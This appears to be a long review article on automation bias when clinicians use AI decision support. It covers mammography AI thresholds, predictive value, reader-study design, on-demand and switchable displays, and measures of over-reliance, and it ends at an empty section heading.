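# Automation bias and selective reliance when clinicians can switch off AI decision support

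## What AI decision support shows a clinician and how its effect on accuracy is measured

AI decision support is software that analyses a patient's images, measurements or records and shows the result to a clinician before they decide what to do. This result, called the AI output, can be a coloured region on a mammogram, a box around a possible polyp during a colonoscopy, a probability that a lung nodule is malignant, or a few paragraphs of diagnostic suggestions from a language model. The clinician still makes the decision and can accept or disregard the output. With some products, they can also hide it or never open it.

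By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Screening mammography, which is routine breast X-rays for women with no known breast disease, is a good first example because screening programmes keep both the images and a record of who turned out to have cancer.

### From image to highlighted region

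A screening examination normally consists of four images, two views of each breast. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a commercial system, Lunit's Insight MMG, that searches each image for suspicious spots and scores them for abnormality from 0 to 100. The highest score in any of the four images is the examination's score. The software draws a coloured mark over any spot that scores 10 or more, and classes the whole examination as positive if its score is 40 or more.

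If the highest-scoring spot on a mammogram scores 6, the software shows no marks. If it scores 99, the software adds a red patch and prints the score under the images. If it scores 25, the software adds a patch even though it has classed the examination as negative, and the radiologist has to decide what the patch means.

Other products mark images differently. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, compared the Lunit system with a Norwegian research model. That model places a square on every view and colours it green, yellow, orange or red as the risk rises, so even a normal mammogram carries a green square.

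AI decision support needs a threshold, the score at which it flags an examination. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but can miss more cancers. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, measured this trade-off on past examinations from the Norwegian screening programme. Their data contained 7,789 cancers. Radiologists had found 5,977 of these at screening, and the other 1,812 were interval cancers, found within two years after a screening that had given the all-clear. The table shows how the results change as the software flags fewer examinations. The counts of flagged cancers come from the paper, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

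| Examinations flagged | Cancers flagged | Cancers not flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 10% | 6,238 (80.1%) | 1,551 | about 95,500 | 6% |
| Highest-scoring 3% | 5,215 (67.0%) | 2,574 | about 25,300 | 17% |
| Highest-scoring 2% | 4,813 (61.8%) | 2,976 | about 15,500 | 24% |
| Highest-scoring 1% | 3,942 (50.6%) | 3,847 | about 6,200 | 39% |

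Going from the strictest setting to the loosest picks up 2,296 more cancers and costs about 89,000 more false flags, or some 39 for each extra cancer. (If anything the table flatters the software, since Hovda and colleagues had only one score per examination and could not check whether the suspicious spot was where the cancer was.)

The same score can also mean different things in different clinics. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a single threshold flagged 23.5% of examinations from Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from Philips machines. Radiologists had found 16 cancers at screening that the software did not flag, and 12 of these came from the Philips device. The best threshold also depends on the type of lesion. Han, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, put it at 19 for mildly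 suspicious lesions and at 63 for more suspicious ones. They studied only 194 patients, all with lesions that a radiologist already considered suspicious, so the exact values can't guide screening.

### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and AUC

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. A clinician looking at a highlighted box wants to know this value, which depends heavily on prevalence, the proportion of people tested who have the disease.

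Take 10,000 women at a screening prevalence of 6 cancers per 1,000, and software with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each, which is in the region of the Norwegian system at its loosest setting. Sixty women have cancer, and the software flags 54 of them. The other 9,940 do not, and the software wrongly flags 10% of those, which is 994 women. That makes 1,048 flags, of which 54 are right. The positive predictive value is 5%, and about eighteen flags in nineteen are false. In general, with prevalence *p*, sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*,

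$$PPV = \frac{Se \cdot p}{Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)}$$

The software in this example is working properly. Healthy women outnumber women with cancer by about 166 to one, so the software can catch most cancers, wrongly flag only a small share of healthy women, and still produce more false flags than correct ones. The absence of a flag, by contrast, is very reassuring, because only 6 of the 8,952 unflagged women have cancer, about 1 in 1,500.

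In real screening data, most flags are false. Martiniussen and colleagues put the share of false flags at slightly under 90% when the top 5% of scores count as positive. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, where cancer was even rarer, software working alone had a specificity of 93.0% and a positive predictive value of 1.5%. The radiologists in the same comparison had a positive predictive value of 0.5%.

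A fourth measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), summarizes the software's performance across all possible thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen examination with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Hovda and colleagues report 0.92 for their system. AUC is useful for comparing products, but it does not reflect the threshold a clinic has picked or how common the disease is, so every row of the table above has the same AUC of 0.92.

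Radiologists can recognise many false flags as false. Martiniussen and colleagues reviewed 120 mammograms that both of their AI models had ranked in the top 5% although the woman stayed free of cancer for six years. Calcifications alone (small calcium deposits, common in healthy breasts) accounted for about 70% of what the models had marked, against 25% in a matching set of mammograms with cancer. The reviewers called 93% of the cases plainly negative when they had the woman's earlier mammograms to compare, and 58% when they did not. These figures overstate how easy it is to recognise a false flag, because the reviewers knew that nobody in the set had cancer and two radiologists had already passed every mammogram in it as normal. The difference that the earlier mammograms made is still informative, because clinicians often have something to go on besides the image that the software scored.

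### The reader study

A radiologist may dismiss a correct mark from the software or follow a wrong one, so the software's accuracy alone does not determine how accurate the radiologist will be with it. Researchers usually test the combination in a multi-reader multi-case study, or reader study for short. Several clinicians read the same set of cases with and without AI, and the researchers score both sets of answers against a known truth, such as a biopsy result or two years of follow-up without cancer. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes the design as one the FDA required for evaluating imaging products before they went on the market.

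The design needs several readers because radiologists differ, and an improvement in one could be specific to that person. Having the same person read the same case under both conditions removes differences in reader skill and case difficulty from the comparison. However, a radiologist who remembers the case has an advantage the second time, so researchers separate the two readings by a wash-out period, often of a month or more.

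The order of reading with and without AI can also affect the measured benefit. The four readers in *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* read every case without AI and then, six weeks later, read every case with it, so any improvement from practice in the first session would be counted as a benefit of the AI. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* avoided this with a crossover design. Each reader read half of the cases with AI and half without, then swapped the halves a month later.

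Reader studies also have a much higher proportion of cases with disease than a clinic does. At 6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, a set with 100 cancers would need almost 17,000, and every reader would have to read them twice, so researchers enrich the set with cancer cases instead. In *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System*, a Japanese mammography study, 21 of the 40 cases were malignant.

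*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review from Oxford, covers 34 reader studies of AI for finding cancer on chest X-rays, CT and MRI. The studies had a median of 5.5 readers and 159.5 images, and on average 49% of the cases had cancer. Most wash-out periods ran from one week to six months. Four studies had no wash-out period, so the reader gave an answer, saw the AI output and could then revise the answer.

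Pooled sensitivity in the review rose from 0.67 without AI to 0.79 with it, and specificity rose from 0.82 to 0.87, but Zhao and colleagues describe the overall difference as not statistically significant. Sensitivity rose more among readers with under five years' experience (0.62 to 0.77) than among those with ten years or more (0.77 to 0.85), though some of these groups had only one reader per study.

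The pooled numbers deserve only moderate trust because the studies were poorly reported. Half of the studies raised concerns about bias, mostly over the order of the readings. Only one study in the pooled estimate stated the threshold behind its sensitivity and specificity, so the average mixes unknown operating points. Just two gave a confidence interval for the difference between reading with and without AI, which is the main quantity these studies are designed to estimate. Poor reporting remains a problem. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung-nodule detection on CT, reports that its own confidence intervals are probably too narrow because none of its included studies published the paired reader-by-case data needed for correct pooling.

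### What changes when disease is rare

Enrichment changes what a flag is worth. Put the software from the worked example into a set where half the cases have cancer, and its positive predictive value goes from 5% to 90%. A reader in that study who goes along with every flag will be right nine times out of ten. The same habit in a screening clinic would be wrong about eighteen times in nineteen. (Studies that count individual marks can look worse than this. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 304 of 420 marked lesions were false positives despite the enrichment.)

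Enrichment also changes how readers perform, even without AI. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists. They did this over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed at about 1% of the cases read. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one sitting. The practice had missed 30% of the cancers in routine work, while the six readers missed 12% in the sitting, where half the cases were cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in routine work.

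A laboratory differs from a clinic in more ways than prevalence, as Evans and colleagues concede, and they could not control who saw which case in the clinic. But search experiments that vary only the frequency of the target give similar results. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 16% to 30% as the target went from appearing in 50% of trials to 10% to 1%. People probably demand more evidence before reporting something they rarely see. Their ability to tell cancer from non-cancer may not change, in which case AUC stays the same while the miss rate rises.

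The choice of baseline can reverse the apparent effect of AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had three radiologists read 758 mammograms from Swedish screening, half of them with cancer, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. In the original screening, sensitivity had been 61% and specificity 98%. In the study, they were 81% and 67% without AI, and 75% and 86% with it. Compared with their session without AI, the radiologists using AI found a net 23 fewer cancers and recalled 71 fewer healthy women for further tests. Compared with the original screening, they found 52 more cancers and recalled 47 more healthy women.

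The comparison with the original screening is rough, because different radiologists did the original reading and knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies. Still, the software's threshold came from ordinary screening, and the software seems to have moved readers back towards ordinary screening behaviour after the enriched set had made them too quick to suspect cancer. The study cannot show whether AI would make radiologists miss cancers in a hospital whose readers don't start out that way, although a hospital that saw only the two study sessions might conclude that it would.

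### Whether the freedom to disregard AI is a safeguard

Most flags are false at screening prevalence, so accuracy depends a good deal on how the clinician responds to them. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and chief medical AI officer, told Knowable Magazine that the ideal radiologist "accepts every time the AI is right and dismisses every time it's wrong".

Letting clinicians reject AI outputs improves accuracy only if they are more likely to reject wrong outputs than correct ones. In the worked example, a radiologist who follows all 1,048 flags recalls 54 women with cancer and 994 without. One who rejects 90% of the false flags and only 10% of the true ones recalls about 49 with cancer and 99 without, which most screening programmes would consider a very good trade-off. One who rejects half of the flags at random recalls 27 with cancer and 497 without. That radiologist misses half of the cancers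 the AI flagged, and the remaining flags are no more likely to be correct than before.

There is reason to expect clinicians to filter out the AI's errors. In Norway, for example, earlier mammograms made false flags easy to spot. But automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence for it warrants, affects the same judgement that clinicians need for this filtering. And a clinician who switches the AI off before seeing its output has to guess whether it would have been useful.

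An ordinary reader study cannot show whether the freedom to ignore or switch off the AI protects patients from its errors, because the researchers decide when the AI is on. Readers can disregard its output but cannot choose whether to see it. In clinics where clinicians do have that choice, they may turn the AI on for cases that are harder or easier than the rest. Simply comparing cases read with and without the AI then mixes the effect of the AI with the difference between the cases. We therefore need to work out both whether this freedom protects patients and what kind of study could show it.

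## The different ways of letting a clinician control the AI

Software makers have at least five ways to let a clinician use or disregard an AI output. The main difference for diagnostic accuracy is what the clinician has already seen when making that choice, because clinicians can't judge an output without seeing it and can't forget it afterward.

| Arrangement | What the clinician can do | What the clinician has seen when choosing |
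|---|---|---|
| Always-on display | Accept or ignore the output, but not avoid it | The case and the output together |
| Switchable display | Show or hide the output, for one case or a whole session | The output, if the display starts on; at most the case, if it starts off |
| On-demand display | Ask for the output, or never ask | The case, but not the output |
| Output after a recorded reading | Keep or revise an answer already given | The case, their own answer and the output |
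| Choice of viewer | Open each examination in software with AI or without it | Only what the list of waiting examinations shows |

With an always-on display, which radiologists call concurrent reading, the clinician decides only whether to believe the output. A switchable display gives more freedom, but how it works in practice depends on what the clinician opens first. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, two radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) on 100 brain scans. For each scan, they could first open either the plain version or a copy on which the software had outlined possible aneurysms in red. A reader who opens the plain scan first is using the AI on demand, but if they open the marked copy first, the display is effectively always on for that case.

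Clinicians can request AI output for a whole case or for a single spot on an image. Some products combine on-demand output with automatic marks. Version 1.5 of Transpara, a commercial mammography system, marked some lesions automatically and gave a score for an unmarked lesion when the user clicked on it, according to *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*.

The fourth arrangement, which radiologists call second-reader mode, depends on the first answer being on record. A clinician who has looked at the image but written nothing down can change their mind after seeing the AI output without anyone noticing, themselves included. A recorded answer also lets researchers count how often the output changed it, and in which direction. (It isn't quite the same as an answer given without AI, since someone who knows that software will check their work may search less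 carefully.)

Choosing a viewer for each examination seems to separate readings with and without AI most cleanly, but the list of waiting examinations can reveal part of the AI's output. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German screening programme in which the list already showed which examinations the AI had tagged as normal.

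### Hiding a highlight after seeing it

Suppose a radiologist opens a chest X-ray with the AI display on, sees a box over the right lung, switches the display off and then reads the image. The software logs that the AI was off when the radiologist signed the report. But the radiologist still knows where the box was, and probably looked there first.

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, measured how much a box on an image changes the way radiologists look at it. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of them with a single nodule or mass. The researchers placed the boxes themselves to imitate software with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Each radiologist read all the X-rays with the boxes and, at least two weeks later, without them, while a camera tracked their eyes.

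On the X-rays where a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists' eyes reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. The radiologists also looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs and spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image. This was a small pilot, and every reader saw the boxes in the first session, so some of the extra time may reflect unfamiliarity with the task. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain as easily why their eyes reached the lesion sooner, because practice would have made them faster in the second session.

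The boxes also changed the radiologists' answers, and affected one radiologist much more than the others. That radiologist's answers matched the boxes in 95% of all cases. Twelve X-rays of healthy lungs carried a false box, and the same radiologist got seven of these right without the boxes and two with them. The other two radiologists each got all twelve right without the boxes, but with them one got eleven right and the other ten.

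Matsumoto and colleagues did not let anyone hide the boxes, so it is unknown how much of this influence would remain if a reader hid them. Hiding a box uncovers the tissue underneath and might help a reader reconsider, but the reader can't go back to judging the case as if they had never seen the box. The safest assumption is that a case counts as read with AI as soon as the output appears on the screen.

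A radiologist who turns the marks on, sees none and turns them off again still knows that the software found nothing. In screening, this is strong evidence that the woman doesn't have cancer, because so few unflagged women do.

### Interactive computer-aided detection in mammography

The most detailed experiments on hiding AI outputs are more than ten years old and used computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of software that marks suspicious spots. Radiologists normally used CAD in second-reader mode, which meant they finished reading the mammogram before switching on the marks (called prompts) to check whether they had overlooked anything. The usual advice was never to drop a finding just because the software hadn't marked it.

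In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, Samulski, Hupse and colleagues (2010) thought that this routine addressed the wrong problem. Earlier research suggested that radiologists often misjudge a cancer they have noticed, rather than overlook it. A prompt adds little when it marks a spot the radiologist has already considered and dismissed, and several studies had found that radiologists dismissed many correct prompts.

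Their alternative was a workstation that kept all marks hidden. A reader who wondered about a spot clicked on it. If the software had marked that spot, the workstation showed a malignancy score and an outline, coloured from yellow to red as suspicion rose. If not, nothing appeared. Readers could not display all the marks at once.

Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who had learned to read mammograms tested the system. They read 120 Dutch screening cases, 40 of which contained a cancer that the original screening had missed but that was visible in hindsight. In a crossover design, everyone read every case with and without CAD and scored how suspicious each finding was from 0 to 100. The researchers calculated the share of cancers each reader located at thresholds where the reader would recall fewer than 10% of the healthy women.

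The last column of the table shows the results of using a formula to average the reader's score with the software's for each spot the reader had reported.

| Readers | Without CAD | Clicking for CAD marks | Scores combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The percentages are low because radiologists had already missed every cancer in the set once. The improvement across all nine readers was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but most of it came from the non-radiologists. One of the four radiologists did worse with CAD, falling from 30.2% to 25.7%, while the formula would have raised the same reader to 37.0%. The radiologists as a group also did better with the formula than with their own judgement, which suggests that they gave the software too little weight,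 although four readers are too few to be sure. Samulski and colleagues attributed the one reader's decline to a lack of training; the radiologists had practised on only 10 to 30 cases.

Clicking added almost no time. Cases took 84.7 seconds on average without CAD and 85.9 seconds with it. The radiologists slowed from 70.0 to 72.8 seconds, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.02).

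The test had no group using ordinary prompts, so it could not show that hiding the marks was better than displaying them. Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, made that comparison. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 mammography examinations twice, once with prompts and once with the click-to-reveal display. Eighty of the examinations contained cancer, including 17 that screening had missed. In the session with prompts, the readers recorded their findings both before and after the prompts appeared, so this session also provided the results for reading without CAD.

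The main measure was in effect the average share of cancers readers located while recalling up to 20% of cancer-free cases. It was 0.57 without CAD and did not change with prompts, but rose to 0.62 when readers clicked for marks. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* gives sensitivities of 84% (67 of 80 cancers) with prompts and 91% (73 of 80) with the click-to-reveal display. The benefit varied considerably between readers. According to Health Imaging, the more experienced readers were better to begin with and gained little or nothing.

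Two complications weaken this result as evidence that hidden marks work better than visible ones. The hidden marks came with a suspiciousness score, while the prompts were bare outlines, so the score could account for some or all of the advantage. The prompts also appeared only after a first reading, so Hupse and colleagues compared an on-demand display with second-reader mode and did not test an always-on display. The published p-value of 0.009 is for the comparison between clicking for marks and reading without CAD, not between clicking and prompts.

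### Why hidden marks help with decisions but not with searching

Reading a mammogram involves finding suspicious spots and then deciding what each one is. A click-to-reveal display can only help with the decision, since the reader has to find a spot before clicking on it. If the reader never looks at a cancer, the display won't show the AI's mark on it.

In return, the reader avoids most of the false marks. Samulski and colleagues set their software to a loose threshold that produced an average of two false marks per image on normal cases, about four times the usual rate for prompts. Of the 587 regions marked in the whole set, 546 were false, and the average reader never opened half of the false ones. Hupse and colleagues similarly attributed their own result to readers not being interrupted by false prompts in unexpected places, and to readers paying closer attention when the score for a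 spot disagreed with their own view of it.

In early results from the same experiment, Karssemeijer, Samulski and colleagues (2008) found that readers clicked on 13.6 locations per case. The software had marked only about five regions per case, so most clicks probably revealed nothing, which may have reassured readers that a doubtful spot was harmless.

How much benefit this arrangement loses depends on how often readers fail to look at a cancer. On average, Samulski and colleagues' readers neither clicked on nor reported 5 of the 41 regions where the software had correctly marked a cancer. This 12% is an upper limit for oversights, because readers may have looked at some of these regions and dismissed them without clicking. The three readers who opened the fewest marked regions (176, 196 and 209) left 8, 7 and 9 of the correct ones unopened and unreported, while the two who opened the most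 (444 and 500) left 3 each. Hidden marks are therefore least likely to help a confident reader who rarely clicks.

As a remedy, Samulski and colleagues suggested that when the reader has finished, the software could display the most suspicious marks that the reader never clicked on. This would help the reader make decisions during the reading and check for oversights at the end, but it would also produce a few false prompts.

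The result may not carry over to current software. Hiding the marks helped partly because so many of them were false. When software makes fewer false marks, hiding them benefits a radiologist less, and never seeing a correct mark does more harm.

### Making people ask, answer or wait before they see the advice

A click-to-reveal display also makes the reader think before seeing the output, which could be useful in itself. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes someone reason through a decision. Doctors already use a few, such as checklists and a deliberate pause before settling on a diagnosis.

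*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these ways of controlling the AI on 199 lay people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and suggested replacing a different one in the rest.

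Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, or give their own answer first and then revise it, or wait 30 seconds while the screen claimed that the AI was processing the image. A further group had no AI. (Each participant actually worked under two of the designs, one after the other.)

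| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Ask, answer first or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs, in which people asked for the AI's advice or thought before it arrived, cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. On meals where the AI was wrong, the share of correct answers more than tripled, but only to 27%, compared with 49% for people without AI. Much of the harm from bad advice therefore remained.

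The gain on those meals did not raise overall accuracy, which was practically the same with immediate advice (56%) and with the forcing designs (57%). If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these group averages imply that people got about 67% of the other meals right with the forcing designs and about 72% with immediate advice. This rough calculation suggests that the extra thinking led people to reject some good suggestions along with the bad ones.

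Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between asking for the advice, answering before seeing it and waiting for it. Each design was tested on only part of the sample, so the three may still differ, and it's unclear whether choosing to see the advice does anything that a simple delay does not. People who enjoy effortful thinking, according to a short questionnaire, benefited more than others. Their share of correct choices of both the ingredient and its best replacement rose from 2% to 11% on the misleading meals, while the rise among the rest, from 3% to 6%, was not statistically significant.

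Choosing a substitute for rice is very different from reading a scan. The participants had no professional training and little at stake, and the AI they used was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept in a treatment recommendation. Doctors may be better at resisting bad advice because they know more, although being busier may make them worse at it.

### AI as a first or second opinion

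*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by a team at Stanford and other US hospitals, varied whether doctors or the AI judged a case first. Seventy physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they had to propose three diagnoses with evidence for and against each, name the most likely one and suggest next steps.

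The AI was a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working with doctors. In the first-opinion group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the AI before answering. In the second-opinion group, 43 physicians answered with their usual resources, such as medical databases and Google, and then pasted both the case and their answers into the AI. The AI replied with its own analysis and compared it with the physician's answers. The physician could then keep or change each answer.

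In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 85% on average with AI as a first opinion and 82% with AI as a second opinion. The trial had no group that worked without AI throughout, so its 75% baseline is the average score of the second-opinion group's initial answers, before seeing the AI's. Some of that group's improvement from 75% to 82% might therefore come from looking at the case again.

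The difference of 3.0 percentage points between the AI-first and AI-second groups was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026), which are the parts that would affect a patient most directly. But this was one of several secondary outcomes, so it needs confirming. Time per case hardly differed, at 631 seconds for the AI-first group and 688 seconds for the AI-second group.

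Physicians in the second-opinion group recorded an answer before seeing the AI, so the trial can also show when the AI made a physician's answer worse, which a comparison of group averages would not. The score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12, and stayed the same in 83.

The AI giving a second opinion was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer, but that answer still influenced its analysis. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group and found that the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's initial ones in 48% of the second-opinion cases. This happened in only 3% of the first-opinion cases, where the AI had not received the physician's answer. Agreement between the physician and a second-opinion AI is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Withholding the physician's answer until the AI has analysed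 the case should solve this. Mammography software doesn't have the problem because it never receives the radiologist's opinion.

These results seem to conflict with those from the meal experiment, where seeing advice immediately misled people. The quality of the advice may explain much of the difference. The AI in the Stanford trial scored 87% on its own, higher than the average physician using it, so a physician who followed it would usually have done well. The meal experiment included wrong suggestions on purpose. Delaying the output protects people from bad advice, so it helps less when the advice is nearly always good. Both Stanford groups had to consult the AI, so the trial did not test what happens when doctors decide for themselves whether to open a chatbot.

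### No direct test of a switchable display

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a switchable display with an always-on one, though clinicians do ask for switches. The radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to form their own impression of a chest X-ray before consulting the AI. They also asked for heatmaps (coloured overlays showing where the AI detects a problem) that they could turn on and off. In *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, Bani (2026) recommends that pathologists do an independent first reading and be able to hide the overlays. Bani mentions that researchers have tested both features but does not say which improves accuracy more.

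Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to choosing how they should control the AI. In the meal experiment, the people who liked and trusted their version of the AI most also tended to do worst when it was wrong.

Recent studies have varied other aspects of AI advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) randomly assigned physicians to one of three forms of advice on supporting the circulation of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to test whether leaving more of the reasoning to the physician would reduce over-reliance. Physicians could not choose when to see the advice. The 228 in the analysis saw it in every case but one, which the researchers picked at random to measure performance without AI. Physicians chose the best treatment in only 47% of those unaided decisions, so there was plenty of room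 for advice to help or harm.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* groups CT studies of lung nodules by when the AI output appeared. When it appeared after the radiologist's own search, sensitivity ranged from 21% to 73% without AI and from 38% to 86% with it. When it was visible throughout, sensitivity ranged from 64% to 72% without AI and from 80% to 84% with it. The two groups are mostly different studies with different software, readers and scans, so these figures can't be used to tell which timing is better. The reading times are also too uncertain to compare. Output after the reader's own search added an estimated 78 seconds per scan, with a confidence interval from 58 seconds saved to 213 seconds added, and the interval for output shown throughout was several times wider.

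No one has yet run the direct comparison, but the most reasonable guess is that whether the display starts on or off matters more than whether the clinician can switch it. If it starts on, clinicians will usually have seen the output before they think of hiding it, so they should behave much like those with an always-on display. If it starts off, they have to decide to look, and the experiments with hidden marks and delayed advice are better evidence of how they will behave.

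## Automation bias: what it is and how strongly wrong outputs mislead

Automation bias is giving an automated output too much weight, and it can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when aneurysm software marks a harmless loop in an artery and the radiologist orders an unnecessary follow-up scan. An omission error is missing something because the software did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes a mammogram with a visible cancer because the software left it unmarked. Lowering the software's threshold for flagging findings makes commission errors more likely and omission errors less likely.

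A clinician's wrong answer that matches the software's wrong output isn't proof of automation bias. Some cancers are hard to see, and a radiologist who misses one that the software also missed might have missed it without the software.

### Complacency, anchoring and reasonable trust

Complacency means checking less carefully because a machine is checking too. It can occur even when the output is right and no error follows. In Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, radiologists warned that having AI results available encourages complacency. Many also worried little about aneurysms the software might miss, because they assumed its maker had tuned it to miss very few.

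Anchoring is a partial shift towards a number someone has seen. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, sees the software's estimate of 40%, and settles on 30%. Moving halfway is often sensible, because the average of two independent estimates tends to be more accurate than either. But if 20% was right and a genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells to be reliable, the pathologist has approved a sample that should have been rejected.

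A serious objection to calling any of this bias is that following a tool that is usually right may be the best policy, even though it sometimes leads a clinician into error. For example, if a clinician answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 of 100 cases, a tool does so in 90, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in about 26 cases, and the tool will be right in 18 of those. A clinician with nothing else to go on should follow the tool in all 26, losing 8 correct answers but gaining 18. An experimenter who looked only at the 8 cases where the tool was wrong would see the clinician repeatedly give up a correct answer for an incorrect one.

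Answering the objection requires counting both the correct readings that clinicians abandoned after seeing the tool's output and the wrong readings that the tool corrected. A correct reading recorded before the clinician saw the output shows that the clinician was able to get the case right, but the 8 abandoned answers in the example show that this evidence isn't enough on its own. If clinicians who switch to the tool's answer lose more correct readings than they gain, they are giving it too much weight.

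*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for sonographers, describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. It's hard to call this reasonable trust, since they had reason to doubt the advice.

The reason for a change matters as well. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) explained why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. Their reasons divided fairly evenly between noticing something the AI had highlighted, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Someone who looks again and finds a lesion has used the output as a prompt to gather evidence, while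 someone who simply defers has not. (People aren't always reliable about why they changed their minds, of course.)

Some of what researchers call automation bias may have little to do with automation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, presented as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

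### Why the same behaviour produces different rates

Researchers measure automation bias in three main ways. They compare accuracy with and without AI on cases where the AI is wrong, count correct first readings that clinicians later reversed, or calculate how far clinicians moved towards the advice. These measures can give very different numbers for the same behaviour.

A hypothetical clinician reads 100 cases, first alone and then with an AI that is wrong in 20 of them. Alone, the clinician gets 14 of those 20 right. With the AI, the clinician changes 7 of the 14 correct readings to match the wrong output and corrects one of the 6 incorrect readings, which leaves 8 right.

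| What the researchers calculate | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong-AI cases, without and with AI | 70% and 40% |
| Correct first readings reversed, as a share of correct first readings on wrong-AI cases | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Correct first readings reversed, as a share of all cases | 7 of 100 (7%) |
| Final answers that match a wrong output | 12 of 20 (60%) |

The 7% would fall to 3.5% if the AI were wrong half as often, even if the clinician were just as easy to mislead. The 60% includes 5 mistakes the clinician had already made alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts errors the same way as the 60%, classing an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion.

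For estimates on a scale, researchers often use the weight of advice. If *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, then

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The pathologist who moved from 20% to 30% after seeing 40% gave the advice a weight of 0.5. The measure applies whether the advice is right or wrong, so a high weight shows influence but not necessarily error. According to research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a sensible person would give independent, well-meant advice a weight of roughly 0.5, but people give it about 0.3 on average.

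### The 2023 mammography benchmark

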